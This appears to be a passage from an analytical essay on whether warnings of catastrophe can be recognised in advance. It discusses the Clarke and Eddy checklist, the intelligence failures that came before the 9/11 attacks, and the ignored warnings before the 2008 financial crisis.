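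Two specialists in the security of industrial control systems, the equipment that runs power stations and factories, provide a second test. Dale Peterson scored the threat of a catastrophic cyberattack on such systems, and Joe Weiss then published his own scores beside Peterson's in Control Global. Both scored the 17 criteria that do not concern the warner, and Weiss gave a higher mark than Peterson on 13 and the same mark on four. On erroneous consensus, for instance, Peterson marked the threat low because he thought experts did not agree that the risk was small, while Weiss marked it high.

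Clarke and Eddy also present Weiss as the Cassandra on this subject. The comparison covers only two people and one threat, but its result is what we would expect if belief in the warning raises the score. Peterson thought the scores mattered less than going through the categories.

Readers have interpreted the criteria differently. In *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review in a US defence journal, Garber (2017) takes scientific reticence to mean that a warner rushes ahead without complete data or proper procedures. Clarke uses the term for other scientists' reluctance to reach a conclusion until the proof is complete, by which time it may be too late. A scorer using Garber's reading could therefore count facts against a warner that Clarke would count in the warner's favour.

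### Using the checklist to direct attention

Clarke and Eddy suggest that society should look harder at the threats with the highest scores, but they do not present the coefficient as proof that a warning is true. Garber reports that they want an analyst to use subjective judgement rather than a formula. They decline to endorse any of the seven current warners. They would also like a small White House office to look for such warnings.

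Clarke has sometimes claimed more than the seven cases support. In his Penn Gazette essay, he wrote that the common attributes should help people tell in advance whether someone is likely to be right or is a baseless alarmist, and that the present-day experts in the book are "very likely to be right".

The modest claim is easier to defend, because the traits could help a government choose which warnings to investigate even if most of the warnings chosen are false. Suppose that examining one warning properly costs 50,000 dollars. Examining all 1,000 warnings in the earlier example would cost 50 million dollars, or 2.5 million for each true warning found. If 30% of mistaken warners have the traits, the government could examine only the 312 warnings from people who have them. It would then spend about 870,000 dollars per true warning found, but would miss two true warnings. If 90% of mistaken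 warners have the traits, it would still spend 2.5 million dollars per true warning found and miss the same two. So even the modest claim depends on how often mistaken warners share the traits.

No published study appears to have tested the coefficient on a mixed set of true and false warnings. The seven warnings from 2017 offer only a weak test. A pandemic arrived within three years, but Big Think points out that researchers in Hong Kong had described the danger in 2007 and President Obama had spoken of it in 2014, so people could have found that warning without a checklist. In a better test, people with different opinions would score many warnings now, and researchers would compare the scores with what happens over the following decades.

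The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about the health effects of technology, including alarms about fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. By the time he studied them, scientists had had 30 to 50 years to decide which were justified. Mazur looked for features that people could have seen at the start of each controversy, such as who first raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it. He claims that these features help in deciding which of today's alarms to take seriously, but not that they can settle which are true.

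Mazur's group includes false alarms as well as true ones, so his method can show whether a feature separates the two. It suits health hazards because scientists can keep studying a chemical until they agree about it. Warnings of wars and terrorist attacks are harder to sort into true and false, as the disputed Israeli alarm of May 1973 shows.

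## Could the warnings about al-Qaeda have been acted on before 11 September 2001?

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist terrorist network that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The official inquiry, usually called the 9/11 Commission, interviewed Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush and published its report in 2004.

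### Warnings and responses in 1998

According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, American intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in a National Intelligence Estimate of July 1995. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable. In 1996 and 1997 they learned that bin Laden, whom they had thought of as a financier, headed his own terrorist group. Their 1997 update of the estimate mentioned him in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. They completed no other estimate on terrorism before September 2001.

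The CIA planned to have Afghan tribesmen raid Osama bin Laden's compound near Kandahar at night, capture him and hand him over for trial. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004) records that the CIA's lead officer in the field put the chance of capturing or killing him at about 40%, while officers at headquarters told the attorney general it was about 30%. The CIA dropped the plan on 29 May 1998 because its leaders feared that civilians would die, and that if bin Laden was killed the raid would look like an assassination.

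On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The bombs killed 224 people, 12 of them Americans, according to a summary of the 9/11 Commission's findings on the Sacred Texts website. Two weeks later the US Navy fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan, where the CIA expected bin Laden to be, and at a factory in Sudan that it suspected of making an ingredient of nerve gas. The missiles probably missed bin Laden by a few hours, and no independent evidence has confirmed the suspicion about the factory. Some Republicans in Congress questioned whether Clinton had timed the strikes to distract attention from a sex scandal.

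Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, wanted to keep striking the camps. Senior officials thought the camps too primitive to be worth expensive missiles, and they worried that more misses would win bin Laden recruits. Lower-level Pentagon officials drafted a paper that proposed a broader strategy and warned that "horrific attacks" might one day force the department to act without a plan. The lead author remembered hearing that a senior official thought the paper too aggressive, and it went no further.

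On 4 December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a memo, "We are at war", and said he wanted no resources or people spared. Only a handful of people received it. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought Tenet meant only the CIA. CIA officials believed they were already doing all they could and thought he meant the other agencies. The 9/11 Commission found that the memo had little overall effect. Tenet had named an enemy and a priority but assigned no specific tasks, and he did not control the other agencies' budgets.

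### The alert of December 1999

On 30 November 1999, Jordanian intelligence overheard an ally of bin Laden tell an extremist in Jordan that the time for training was over. The police arrested 16 people who were planning to attack a hotel, border crossings and Christian holy sites popular with tourists. Washington reacted quickly, according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004). The CIA warned that the plot was probably one of several timed for the new millennium, and the Principals Committee met on the night of 8 December. It told Clarke's interagency committee, the Counterterrorism Security Group, to plan how to disrupt the others. The CIA worked with foreign services to arrest or disrupt suspects in eight countries.

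On 14 December 1999, customs officers at a ferry port in Washington State searched the car of a nervous driver arriving from Canada and found explosives. The driver, Ahmed Ressam, was an Algerian who had trained in Afghanistan and meant to bomb Los Angeles airport. The FBI then asked for an unprecedented number of wiretaps and briefed other agencies in person, which it seldom did. Ressam's arrest dominated the television news for a week.

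The alert was less effective than it looks. It appears to have played no part in Ressam's arrest. The inspector who referred him for a closer search credited training and experience. On 3 January 2000 al-Qaeda tried to blow up an American warship at Aden, in Yemen, and failed only because the attackers' overloaded boat sank. American officials did not learn of the attempt at the time.

In January 2000, CIA officers tracked a suspected terrorist, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Malaysia, then lost him and his companions in Bangkok. The CIA knew that he had an American visa but did not tell the FBI or ask the State Department to put him on its watchlist. On 15 January he flew to Los Angeles with Nawaf al-Hazmi. Both men were among the hijackers on 11 September 2001. In March 2000 the CIA's Bangkok station reported Hazmi's flight in a cable, but nobody followed it up.

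In October 2000 al-Qaeda attacked another warship at Aden, the USS *Cole*, and killed 17 sailors. Neither Clinton nor Bush retaliated before September 2001.

### Clarke's memo of 25 January 2001

Clinton recalled telling Bush before the handover that bin Laden and al-Qaeda would be by far his biggest threat. Bush was sure that Clinton had mentioned terrorism but did not remember hearing much about al-Qaeda. Clarke stayed in his post, and five days after the inauguration he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser. He asked for an urgent review by the Principals Committee to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a smaller problem that alarmists were exaggerating. He also wanted a decision on how to respond to the *Cole* attack, and covert aid for Uzbekistan and for the Northern Alliance, the Afghan faction fighting the Taliban government that sheltered bin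 Laden.

Clarke was giving strategic warning. Another paper he sent Rice that month said al-Qaeda had people inside the United States, a conclusion based on past cases, not new reports. Rice did not reply directly. She had decided that Clarke should report through the Deputies Committee, made up of the officials just below cabinet rank, and she wanted the deputies to settle a policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan first. The deputies discussed al-Qaeda on 30 April, when the CIA told them there would be more attacks. A draft directive to eliminate the network circulated in June.

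### The reports of the summer

Threat reports rose sharply in the spring and peaked in June and July. On 28 June, Clarke told Rice that he and analysts at four agencies expected a major attack or series of attacks in July. Bush received more than 40 intelligence items related to bin Laden between his inauguration and 10 September. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the reports gave few details of time, place, method or target, and most concerned targets overseas.

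The government reacted strongly abroad. Military commanders put troops in six countries on the highest alert and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain. The embassy in Yemen closed, and operations against al-Qaeda cells involved 20 countries.

The US government did much less at home. On 2 July the FBI told police forces that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the United States, although it could not rule one out. Clarke's group briefed domestic agencies on 5 July, but attendees understood that they could not send advisories to their field offices. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefed individual airlines 27 times between May and the attacks. Two of the briefings covered hijacking overseas and none covered suicide hijacking.

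In mid-July, reports began to suggest that bin Laden had delayed his plans, perhaps by two months. Clarke told Rice on 27 July that the surge in reporting had stopped and urged her to keep readiness high.

Also in July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and to two agents in New York about the number of suspicious people attending aviation schools in Arizona. He thought bin Laden might be sending students there, and asked the FBI to list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on his requests, and no manager at headquarters saw the memo until after the attacks. The agent was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots, and the Commission doubted that following his advice would have uncovered the plot.

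### The brief of 6 August and the leads that followed

Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered in the President's Daily Brief of 6 August, under the title "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The analysts mostly described bin Laden's ambitions and associates since 1997. They said they could not confirm a 1998 report of a plan to hijack an aircraft and bargain for prisoners, but that the FBI had since noticed suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, and was running about 70 investigations it considered related to bin Laden. They gave no date, target or method for an attack.

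Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he considered the report historical and found the 70 investigations heartening. The version that went to a wider group the next day, including the attorney general's office, left out the suspected hijacking preparations and the investigations. The Commission found no sign that he and his top advisers again discussed a possible attack inside the United States before 11 September.

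On 15 August the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. He could not plausibly explain the 32,000 dollars in his bank account. Immigration officers detained him for overstaying his visa. The case agent suspected a hijacking plan, but headquarters did not think there was enough evidence for a warrant to search Moussaoui's laptop. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to alarm people, a Minneapolis supervisor answered that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent said this would not happen. Tenet heard about the case on 23 August, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but saw no connection to al-Qaeda and did not raise it with the White House.

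Meanwhile an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA was rereading the old cables about the Malaysian meeting in her free time, at a colleague's request. On 21 August she found the one about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. The next day immigration officials told her and a colleague that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July. The State Department added both men to its watchlist on 24 August. On 28 August FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days. The search went to one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead. On 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

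The Principals Committee held its first meeting on al-Qaeda on 4 September. In a note to Rice that day, Clarke asked officials to imagine a future day when hundreds of Americans were dead. On 10 September the deputies agreed on a three-stage strategy that could end in covert action to topple the Taliban's leaders, but Bush had not yet signed the directive when the hijackers attacked.

### The Commission's four failures

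The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

Some officials had imagined a suicide hijacking, but no agency had planned for one. FAA analysts described one in August 1999 and judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners rejected an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence officers had developed a routine for anticipating surprise attacks. They imagined how the enemy might attack, listed the signs, collected information on them, and prepared defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not do this for attacks using aircraft. The Commission thought that if it had, analysts would soon have seen that the terrorists needed a suicide pilot, and would have known to look for suspicious flight students.

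The policy failure was that the government dealt with terrorism by prosecuting individuals or punishing hostile states, and al-Qaeda fitted neither approach. Officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations thought an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable. The government's capabilities were weakest inside the United States. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counter-terrorism, said he wished he had 500 analysts looking at the threat information instead of two. The management failure, according to the 9/11 Commission, was that nobody ran a case from beginning to end as suspects moved between countries. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists without an attending physician to make them work as a team.

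### Whether anyone could have seen the attack coming

Richard Posner, a federal judge, made the best-known criticism of the 9/11 Commission's report in a 2004 review for *The New York Times*. He thought the Commission had started from the attack and found faults in whatever came before it. In his view, governments find it almost impossible to act effectively against something that has never happened, and precautions that seem obvious afterwards were politically and psychologically infeasible beforehand.

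The summer's reporting supports Posner's view. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings of terrorist threats, and that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been just one more speculative theory. The Commission could not say for certain that even the most dramatic reports of June and July were connected to the September plot. These reports fit Wohlstetter's idea of noise well.

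By late August 2001 the FBI knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, had entered the United States, and it wanted to find him because of a possible link to the bombing of the USS *Cole*. It had reason to look for him without predicting an attack. He and Nawaf al-Hazmi, another future hijacker, had used their real names in the country, and the 9/11 Commission thought that a bigger effort might have found them, though only with luck. The FBI could then have detained them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case.

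The earlier rule for acting on doubtful warnings helps estimate the value of the search. Officials could not have known how many people would die, but Clarke was writing of hundreds. If putting 20 agents on the search for a few weeks had a one in 100 chance of preventing an attack that would kill 300 people, it would save three lives on average, which is a good use of the agents. But doing the same for all of the FBI's roughly 70 investigations would have taken about 1,400 agents, so the decision depended on seeing that Mihdhar's case was more serious than most. The CIA had evidence of this, because in January 2001 a source had identified a senior organiser of the *Cole* bombing in a photograph from the Malaysian meeting. The FBI's *Cole* investigators did not learn of that identification until after the attacks.

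Arresting the two men might not have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission noted that neither was a pilot and that al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country.

### Why 1999 and 2001 went differently

Comparing 2001 with the alert of December 1999 is the closest thing to a controlled test, because many of the same officials, including Clarke and Tenet, handled both. In May 2001 Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, rated the threat at 7 out of 10, compared with 8 at the millennium, and the reports grew more alarming after that.

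| | December 1999 | Summer 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border, with bomb-making materials | Many vague reports, mostly about targets abroad |
| Likely date | Around the new year | Officials feared 4 July, which passed quietly |
| Cabinet-level officials | Met constantly, by the national security adviser's account | Held no formal meeting on al-Qaeda until 4 September |
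| FBI | Briefed other agencies in person | Little sign of concern in field offices outside New York |
| Public | Heavy press and television coverage | Little in the news about terrorism |

Comparing 1999 with 2001 is an imperfect test because several things changed at once. In 1999 people were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the year. By 2001 a new administration was in office, and Clarke no longer had direct access to the principals. The difference in evidence may matter most. Even after the arrests in Jordan, Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, saw no need for a public alarm at home. The domestic response grew only after customs officers found explosives in Ressam's car.

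Moussaoui's arrest was the nearest equivalent to Ressam's in 2001, but he had no bomb, and the evidence was his flying lessons and a suspicious bank balance. British intelligence learned on 13 September that he had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. Ressam, by then cooperating with investigators, also recognised him from the camps, and the FBI could have asked Ressam about him at any time. If either fact had come out in August, the case might have had the same effect as Ressam's.

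The Commission thought that shared information was at least as important in 1999 as the worry about computers. Tenet's experience suggests that sharing alone would not have been enough. In August 2001 he knew about the summer's threats and a Muslim extremist learning to fly a 747, but he did not connect them. Clarke's committee had met daily in December 1999, so people looking for a puzzling arrest would quickly have heard of one. The committee did not meet to discuss the brief of 6 August 2001.

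The 1999 alert is therefore only a partial answer to Posner's argument. The government mobilised against an attack that had not yet happened, but its full response at home came only after someone was arrested with explosives. In 2001 it could have publicised Moussaoui's arrest and the possibility of a hijacking without finding the rest of the plot. The Commission thought this news might have made al-Qaeda call off or change the operation.

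### Whether leaders failed to act

The former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief includes the brief of 6 August among accurate warnings that governments did not act on. It is a weaker example than its reputation suggests, because it contained nothing specific that the president could have stopped. A better criticism is that nobody checked the FBI's count of 70 investigations, which reassured him. The CIA had only repeated it, and a phone call might have established what those investigations were.

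Leaders did act on the warnings about targets overseas, so it is hard to say they refused to listen. At home, the agencies had no plan and nobody told them to make one. Rice and her deputy did not think coordinating domestic agencies was their job. Thomas Pickard, the acting FBI director, says Attorney General John Ashcroft told him he did not want to hear about the threats any more. Ashcroft denies this, but he did say he had assumed the FBI was doing what it needed to do, and that in retrospect the assumption was dangerous.

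The seven-month wait between Clarke's memo and the principals' meeting, the usual evidence of inaction, is good evidence that the government ranked al-Qaeda below other problems, but not that this ranking caused the disaster. Clarke admitted to the 9/11 Commission that carrying out his advice immediately would not have prevented the attacks. His main proposals concerned Afghanistan, where the CIA expected its covert programme to need about five years of heavy spending. Hazmi, one of the hijackers, had been in the United States since January 2000.

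Domestic measures were more likely to have mattered. The Commission mentions longer no-fly lists, stronger cockpit doors and training crews to expect a different kind of hijacking. Some of these would have been expensive, and officials would have struggled to defend them when al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans and no polling organisation was asking about terrorism in major national surveys. Briefing airlines that a hijacker might want to crash the plane would have been much cheaper. The FAA did raise the possibility in a presentation to airlines and airports, but said there was no sign of any group thinking that way.

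### Beliefs and routines

Officials missed the significance of much of the late evidence because of assumptions that had once been reasonable. When a report gave no location for an attack, they assumed it would be overseas, as the previous ones had been. The 9/11 Commission found that US foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks abroad while domestic agencies waited for evidence of sleeper cells at home, so nobody was looking for foreigners who would come to the United States to attack it.

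The rules for sharing information had a similar effect. An FBI agent investigating the *Cole* bombing wanted to join the search for Mihdhar, but an analyst told him that criminal investigators could not use the intelligence behind the search. He wrote back angrily that someday someone would die. The analyst had misunderstood the rules, and he was entitled to take part.

How the CIA filed its cases mattered too. It classed Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was directing the plot, as a freelance terrorist already under indictment, so it gave his case to a branch that tracked fugitives and did not analyse intelligence. In June 2001 the CIA reported that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States for attacks. On 28 August it received a cable giving his nickname as Mukhtar, a name its analysts had been linking to terrorist planning since April. Nobody put these reports together, and no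 unit had the job of doing so.

These mistakes support the organisational view better than the delay over Clarke's memo does, and they match Zegart's account of agencies that had not adapted since the Cold War. But investigators found them by working back from the plot, and similar mistakes in cases that did not lead to an attack have left no record.

### Clarke as a Cassandra

Clarke fits much of the checklist that he later published with Eddy. He had years of expertise and a strong sense of responsibility, and the White House knew him as someone who "broke china". Rice kept him on because she wanted an experienced crisis manager, so his manner does not seem to have stopped officials from listening to him. He correctly warned that a major attack was coming and might hit the United States, but he expected it in July.

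An official using the checklist would also have had trouble separating him from experts who disagreed. A few months before the attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counter-terrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because they were not typical of the terrorism Americans were likely to face. He was right about most terrorism, and an official scoring expertise in early 2001 would have rated both men highly.

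The agent in Phoenix also had expertise, and data from his own investigations. But the managers at headquarters to whom he addressed his warning did not see it before the attacks, so they could not have scored it.

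## Were the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis heard and rejected?

Unlike the Phoenix agent's memo, most of the warnings before the 2008 financial crisis were public, and several of the people who gave them spoke directly to officials who could have acted.

American house prices peaked in 2006. By the middle of 2007, so many borrowers were defaulting on subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) that some mortgage companies and hedge funds failed. Between March and September 2008 the US government rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, lenders around the world stopped trusting one another. Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011) call the result the worst crisis since the 1930s. They wrote their report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the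 Financial and Economic Crisis*, for the office that evaluates the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to alert them to risks.

A fall in house prices need not have done so much damage. Lenders had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them, a practice called securitisation. Much of the risk had stayed with big banks and companies linked to them, though many experts believed securitisation had spread it thinly among investors. Many of these institutions relied on short-term borrowing. Once homeowners defaulted, nobody could tell which institutions were sound, and the short-term funding disappeared. Someone could foresee the fall in prices without foreseeing the banking panic, and an official warned only about prices would have prepared for a recession instead.

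### Brooksley Born on derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks negotiated many derivatives privately, "over the counter", instead of trading them on an exchange. The case study *Lessons Learned?* puts the face value of this market at 29 trillion dollars in 1998.

On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, asked for public comments on whether its rules for the derivatives market were still adequate. Its chair, Brooksley Born, said the market had changed so much in a few years that the agency had to review its regulations (CFTC, 1998). Within hours, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chair Arthur Levitt issued a *Joint Statement* (1998) declaring "grave concerns"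 and questioning the CFTC's authority. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, had telephoned Born earlier that year and said that 13 bankers in his office believed she would "cause the worst financial crisis since World War II". After the joint statement, the Treasury proposed a law to stop the CFTC from acting, which Born opposed before a Senate committee (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

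Born's opponents worried that if the CFTC decided these contracts were futures, a court might find many existing ones unenforceable, and a party that was losing money could refuse to pay. The SEC insisted that ordinary swaps, in which two parties exchange payments, were not futures. So Rubin and his colleagues were also warning of a danger without close precedent. But Born had only asked questions, and Congress could have protected the existing contracts while letting her collect the answers.

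In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and members of the U.S. Congress asked a group of regulators to study derivatives. Brooksley Born, who had chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), left office before the group reported. Senators later discussed the group's unanimous findings at hearings. In 2000 Congress exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's control.

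Born warned that regulators knew too little about a large market and had too little power over it, but she did not predict a housing crash. Ten years later the government had to rescue the insurer AIG. CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reports that AIG had sold 79 billion dollars of insurance contracts on mortgage-backed securities.

### Claudio Borio and William White on credit booms

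In August 2003, two economists from the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks, presented a paper to central bankers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In the published version, *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, Borio and White (2004) argued that low inflation could hide a dangerous boom in credit and asset prices. Such a boom could continue for years because central banks raised interest rates mainly when inflation rose. Borio and White wanted central banks to be ready to raise rates against a boom even when inflation was low.

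Most central bankers replied that they could not reliably identify a bubble, and that it was better to cut rates after one burst than to slow the whole economy beforehand. The objection was reasonable, because higher rates put people out of work. Borio and White had also given only strategic warning, without specifying a date or a country. Officials whom Lamdany and colleagues interviewed after the crisis often named White as one of the few outsiders who had expressed grave concern and been largely ignored.

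### Edward Gramlich on subprime lending

*Fed Shrugged as Subprime Crisis Spread* (Andrews, 2007) reported that Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor from 1997 to 2005 who was worried about borrowers, privately urged the Fed in 2000 to send examiners into mortgage lenders affiliated with national banks. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, rebuffed him. Ellen Seidman, who directed the Office of Thrift Supervision, told Congress in February 2000 that her office had been warning about subprime lending since June 1998, according to ProPublica's *The Regulators Who Saw Crisis Coming*. The federal agencies did not finish their standards for subprime loans until 29 June 2007, when many of the lenders had already gone out of business.

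Greenspan later said that auditing so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort and might have found little. He also told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he "really didn't get it" until late 2005 and 2006. *Fed Had Plenty of Warning on Mortgage Issues*, an opinion piece in American Banker, replies that its writers' institute discussed subprime lending with him at length in 2002 and that he declined its suggestions.

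Gramlich's warning was specific, came from inside the Fed and proposed a modest response that would have shown the Fed how bad the loans were. The Fed's refusal is the hardest to defend of all those before the crisis. But Gramlich did not press the point hard. *Subprime Mortgages* (2008), a blog post about his book of that name, quotes a *New York Times* report that even he admitted he could have pushed earlier for reform. He also did not foresee a collapse of the banking system. Near the end of his life, in *Booms and Busts*, he compared subprime lending with the canal and railway booms, in which many investors lost heavily but the canals and railways remained useful.

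### Raghuram Rajan at Jackson Hole

The 2005 Jackson Hole conference was a tribute to Greenspan, who was about to retire. Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, had prepared a paper on how finance had changed during Greenspan's years in office. He concluded in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) that under some conditions economies might be more exposed to financial turmoil than before.

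Rajan argued that an investment manager who earns more by beating his rivals has a reason to take risks that bring small gains in most years and a large loss once in a while, because for a long time the extra profit looks like skill. He also has a reason to copy other managers, since few clients will blame him for a loss that everybody shares. Low interest rates strengthen both incentives. Rajan thought that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and cause a liquidity crisis, in which even sound institutions cannot borrow. He called this unlikely and asked for closer supervision.

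Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, answered the paper point by point in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He set out what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which held that private parties usually protect themselves well, and that government regulation can weaken this protection by making people careless. He argued that new financial products had spread risk and made the system more resilient, and that banks and fund companies in the market "for the long haul" would not let employees chase short-term gains. He also noted that output and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years.

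Twenty calm years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If the chance of a crisis were 3% a year, and each year were independent, a country would have a 54% chance of going twenty years without one. At 1% a year, the chance would be 82%, only about one and a half times as high. Kohn had better evidence in the events of 2001 to 2003, when share prices fell sharply and more companies defaulted but lenders did not cut off credit. But investors had bought most of those shares with their own money, while banks held mortgage securities largely with borrowed money, so the earlier losses did not test the weakness that mattered in 2008.

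Summers, who had since served as Treasury Secretary, was blunter. The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) repeats the story that he called Rajan's warnings misguided or Luddite. The Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2005) contains a comparison between finance and transport that writers usually attribute to him. People once travelled under their own power, then came to depend on planes, trains and a few large hubs. The worst accidents became much bigger, but hardly anybody would want to go back. The comparison is reasonable, but flying became safe partly because governments license pilots, inspect aircraft and investigate crashes, and Rajan wanted closer supervision of finance.

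### Robert Shiller on house prices

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, compared the rise in American house prices with their long history and in 2005 told investors and the general public that speculation was driving the increase. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan partly answered this argument that June, when he told Congress that he saw "froth" in some local markets but thought a national bubble unlikely.

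Shiller's warning was heard. Lamdany and colleagues point out that by 2006 he and his colleague Karl Case wrote that nearly every news magazine and newspaper in America had announced the bursting of the bubble. The IMF repeatedly called house prices in rich countries high, but its main report on the world economy looked almost entirely at how a fall would affect the economy outside finance. In April 2006, shortly before prices peaked, the IMF wrote that a slowing housing market would probably have a limited effect on the financial sector.

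Shiller advised the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until 2004. In a newspaper column after the crash, he recalled that he had warned of bubbles only gently in that role because he felt vulnerable expressing an unusual opinion.

### Who foresaw the mechanism

The evaluators separated analysts who expected a housing slump from those who connected it with a financial collapse. Their list also includes the economist Nouriel Roubini, the fund manager Michael Burry and some of the IMF's own staff.

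| Warner | What the warner foresaw | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Born, 1998 | Danger from derivatives that no regulator oversaw | Any link to housing |
| Gramlich, 2000 | Bad loans and harm to borrowers | Collapse of large banks |
| Borio and White, 2003 | Credit booms that low inflation hides | Where and when one would end |
| Shiller, 2005 | A fall in house prices | How losses would spread through the banks |
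| Rajan, 2005 | Hidden risks and a freeze in lending between banks | Mortgages as the trigger |
| Burry, 2005 | The failure of subprime securities | A public warning, since he was betting on it privately |
| IMF financial experts, 2006 | Mortgage losses that might spread between institutions | A judgement that this was likely |
| Roubini, 2006 | A housing bust that would hurt the institutions holding mortgage risk | An official position from which to press the case |

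IMF experts came close to predicting the crisis in a background paper for talks between governments, but nobody followed it up. They wrote that banks in several countries were heavily exposed to the American mortgage market, that nobody knew where the risk had ended up, and that losses might spread from one institution to another.

Each of these warnings covered only part of the problem. Together they gave a nearly complete account of it two years before Lehman failed, but a regulator would have had to combine them and have a reason to choose these papers over the many reassuring ones.

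### The inquiry commission's verdict

Congress appointed the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which heard from more than 700 witnesses and reported in January 2011. In its *Conclusions*, the commission called the crisis avoidable and blamed ill-prepared policymakers and failures of regulation, corporate governance and ethics. It accused the leaders of finance and government of ignoring warnings and rejected the excuse that nobody could have seen the crisis coming.

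All six Democrats signed the report and all four Republicans dissented, so the verdict carries less weight than a unanimous one would. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the dissent by Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, lists ten essential causes, including global capital flows and the underpricing of risk. According to RTTNews, the three rejected as too simplistic the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis. They also objected that the majority largely ignored how international the crisis was. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate dissent that blamed the government's efforts to widen home ownership. The article *FCIC report* calls the two dissents inconsistent with each other.

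The international objection is strong because Iceland, Ireland, Spain and Britain had property booms, rising debts or oversized banks under their own regulators. But those regulators may have made similar mistakes, so the objection does not show that the crisis was unavoidable. The IMF praised Spain for making its banks set aside extra reserves during the boom, but did not recommend the policy to Ireland or Britain.

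Calling the crisis avoidable is also a claim about its causes, which is a separate question from whether officials were warned. Stricter lending rules could have prevented many of the bad loans even if nobody had foreseen a crash. So the majority could be right about the causes, and an official who had received only Shiller's warning could still reasonably say he had not known the banks were in danger.

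### What the IMF did with Rajan's warning

The IMF's experience comes closer to explaining why a warning failed. Its chief economist, Rajan, had described how lending might freeze, and the IMF posted his speech on its website, but Lamdany and colleagues found that it influenced neither the IMF's programme of work nor its main publications. The explanation they heard most often was that staff had thought the danger improbable, mainly because most saw financial markets as inherently stable. Some people told them that rivalry was to blame, because others at the IMF had objected to Rajan taking the lead on financial questions.

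The evaluators concluded that "a high degree of groupthink" had hindered the IMF's staff. They meant that close-knit economists with similar training approached problems with the same assumptions and did not question them. Staff believed that market discipline would keep large institutions safe and that crises happened in poorer countries. They were also in awe of the American and British authorities, who had more data and many more economists.

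IMF staff also kept quiet to protect themselves. Several senior staff members said that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional forecast that proved wrong. Some thought the IMF's management would not support them against a large country. One said that you cannot speak the truth to governments that own you. But staff who worked on the United States reported no open pressure to change their findings, so much of their silence was probably voluntary.

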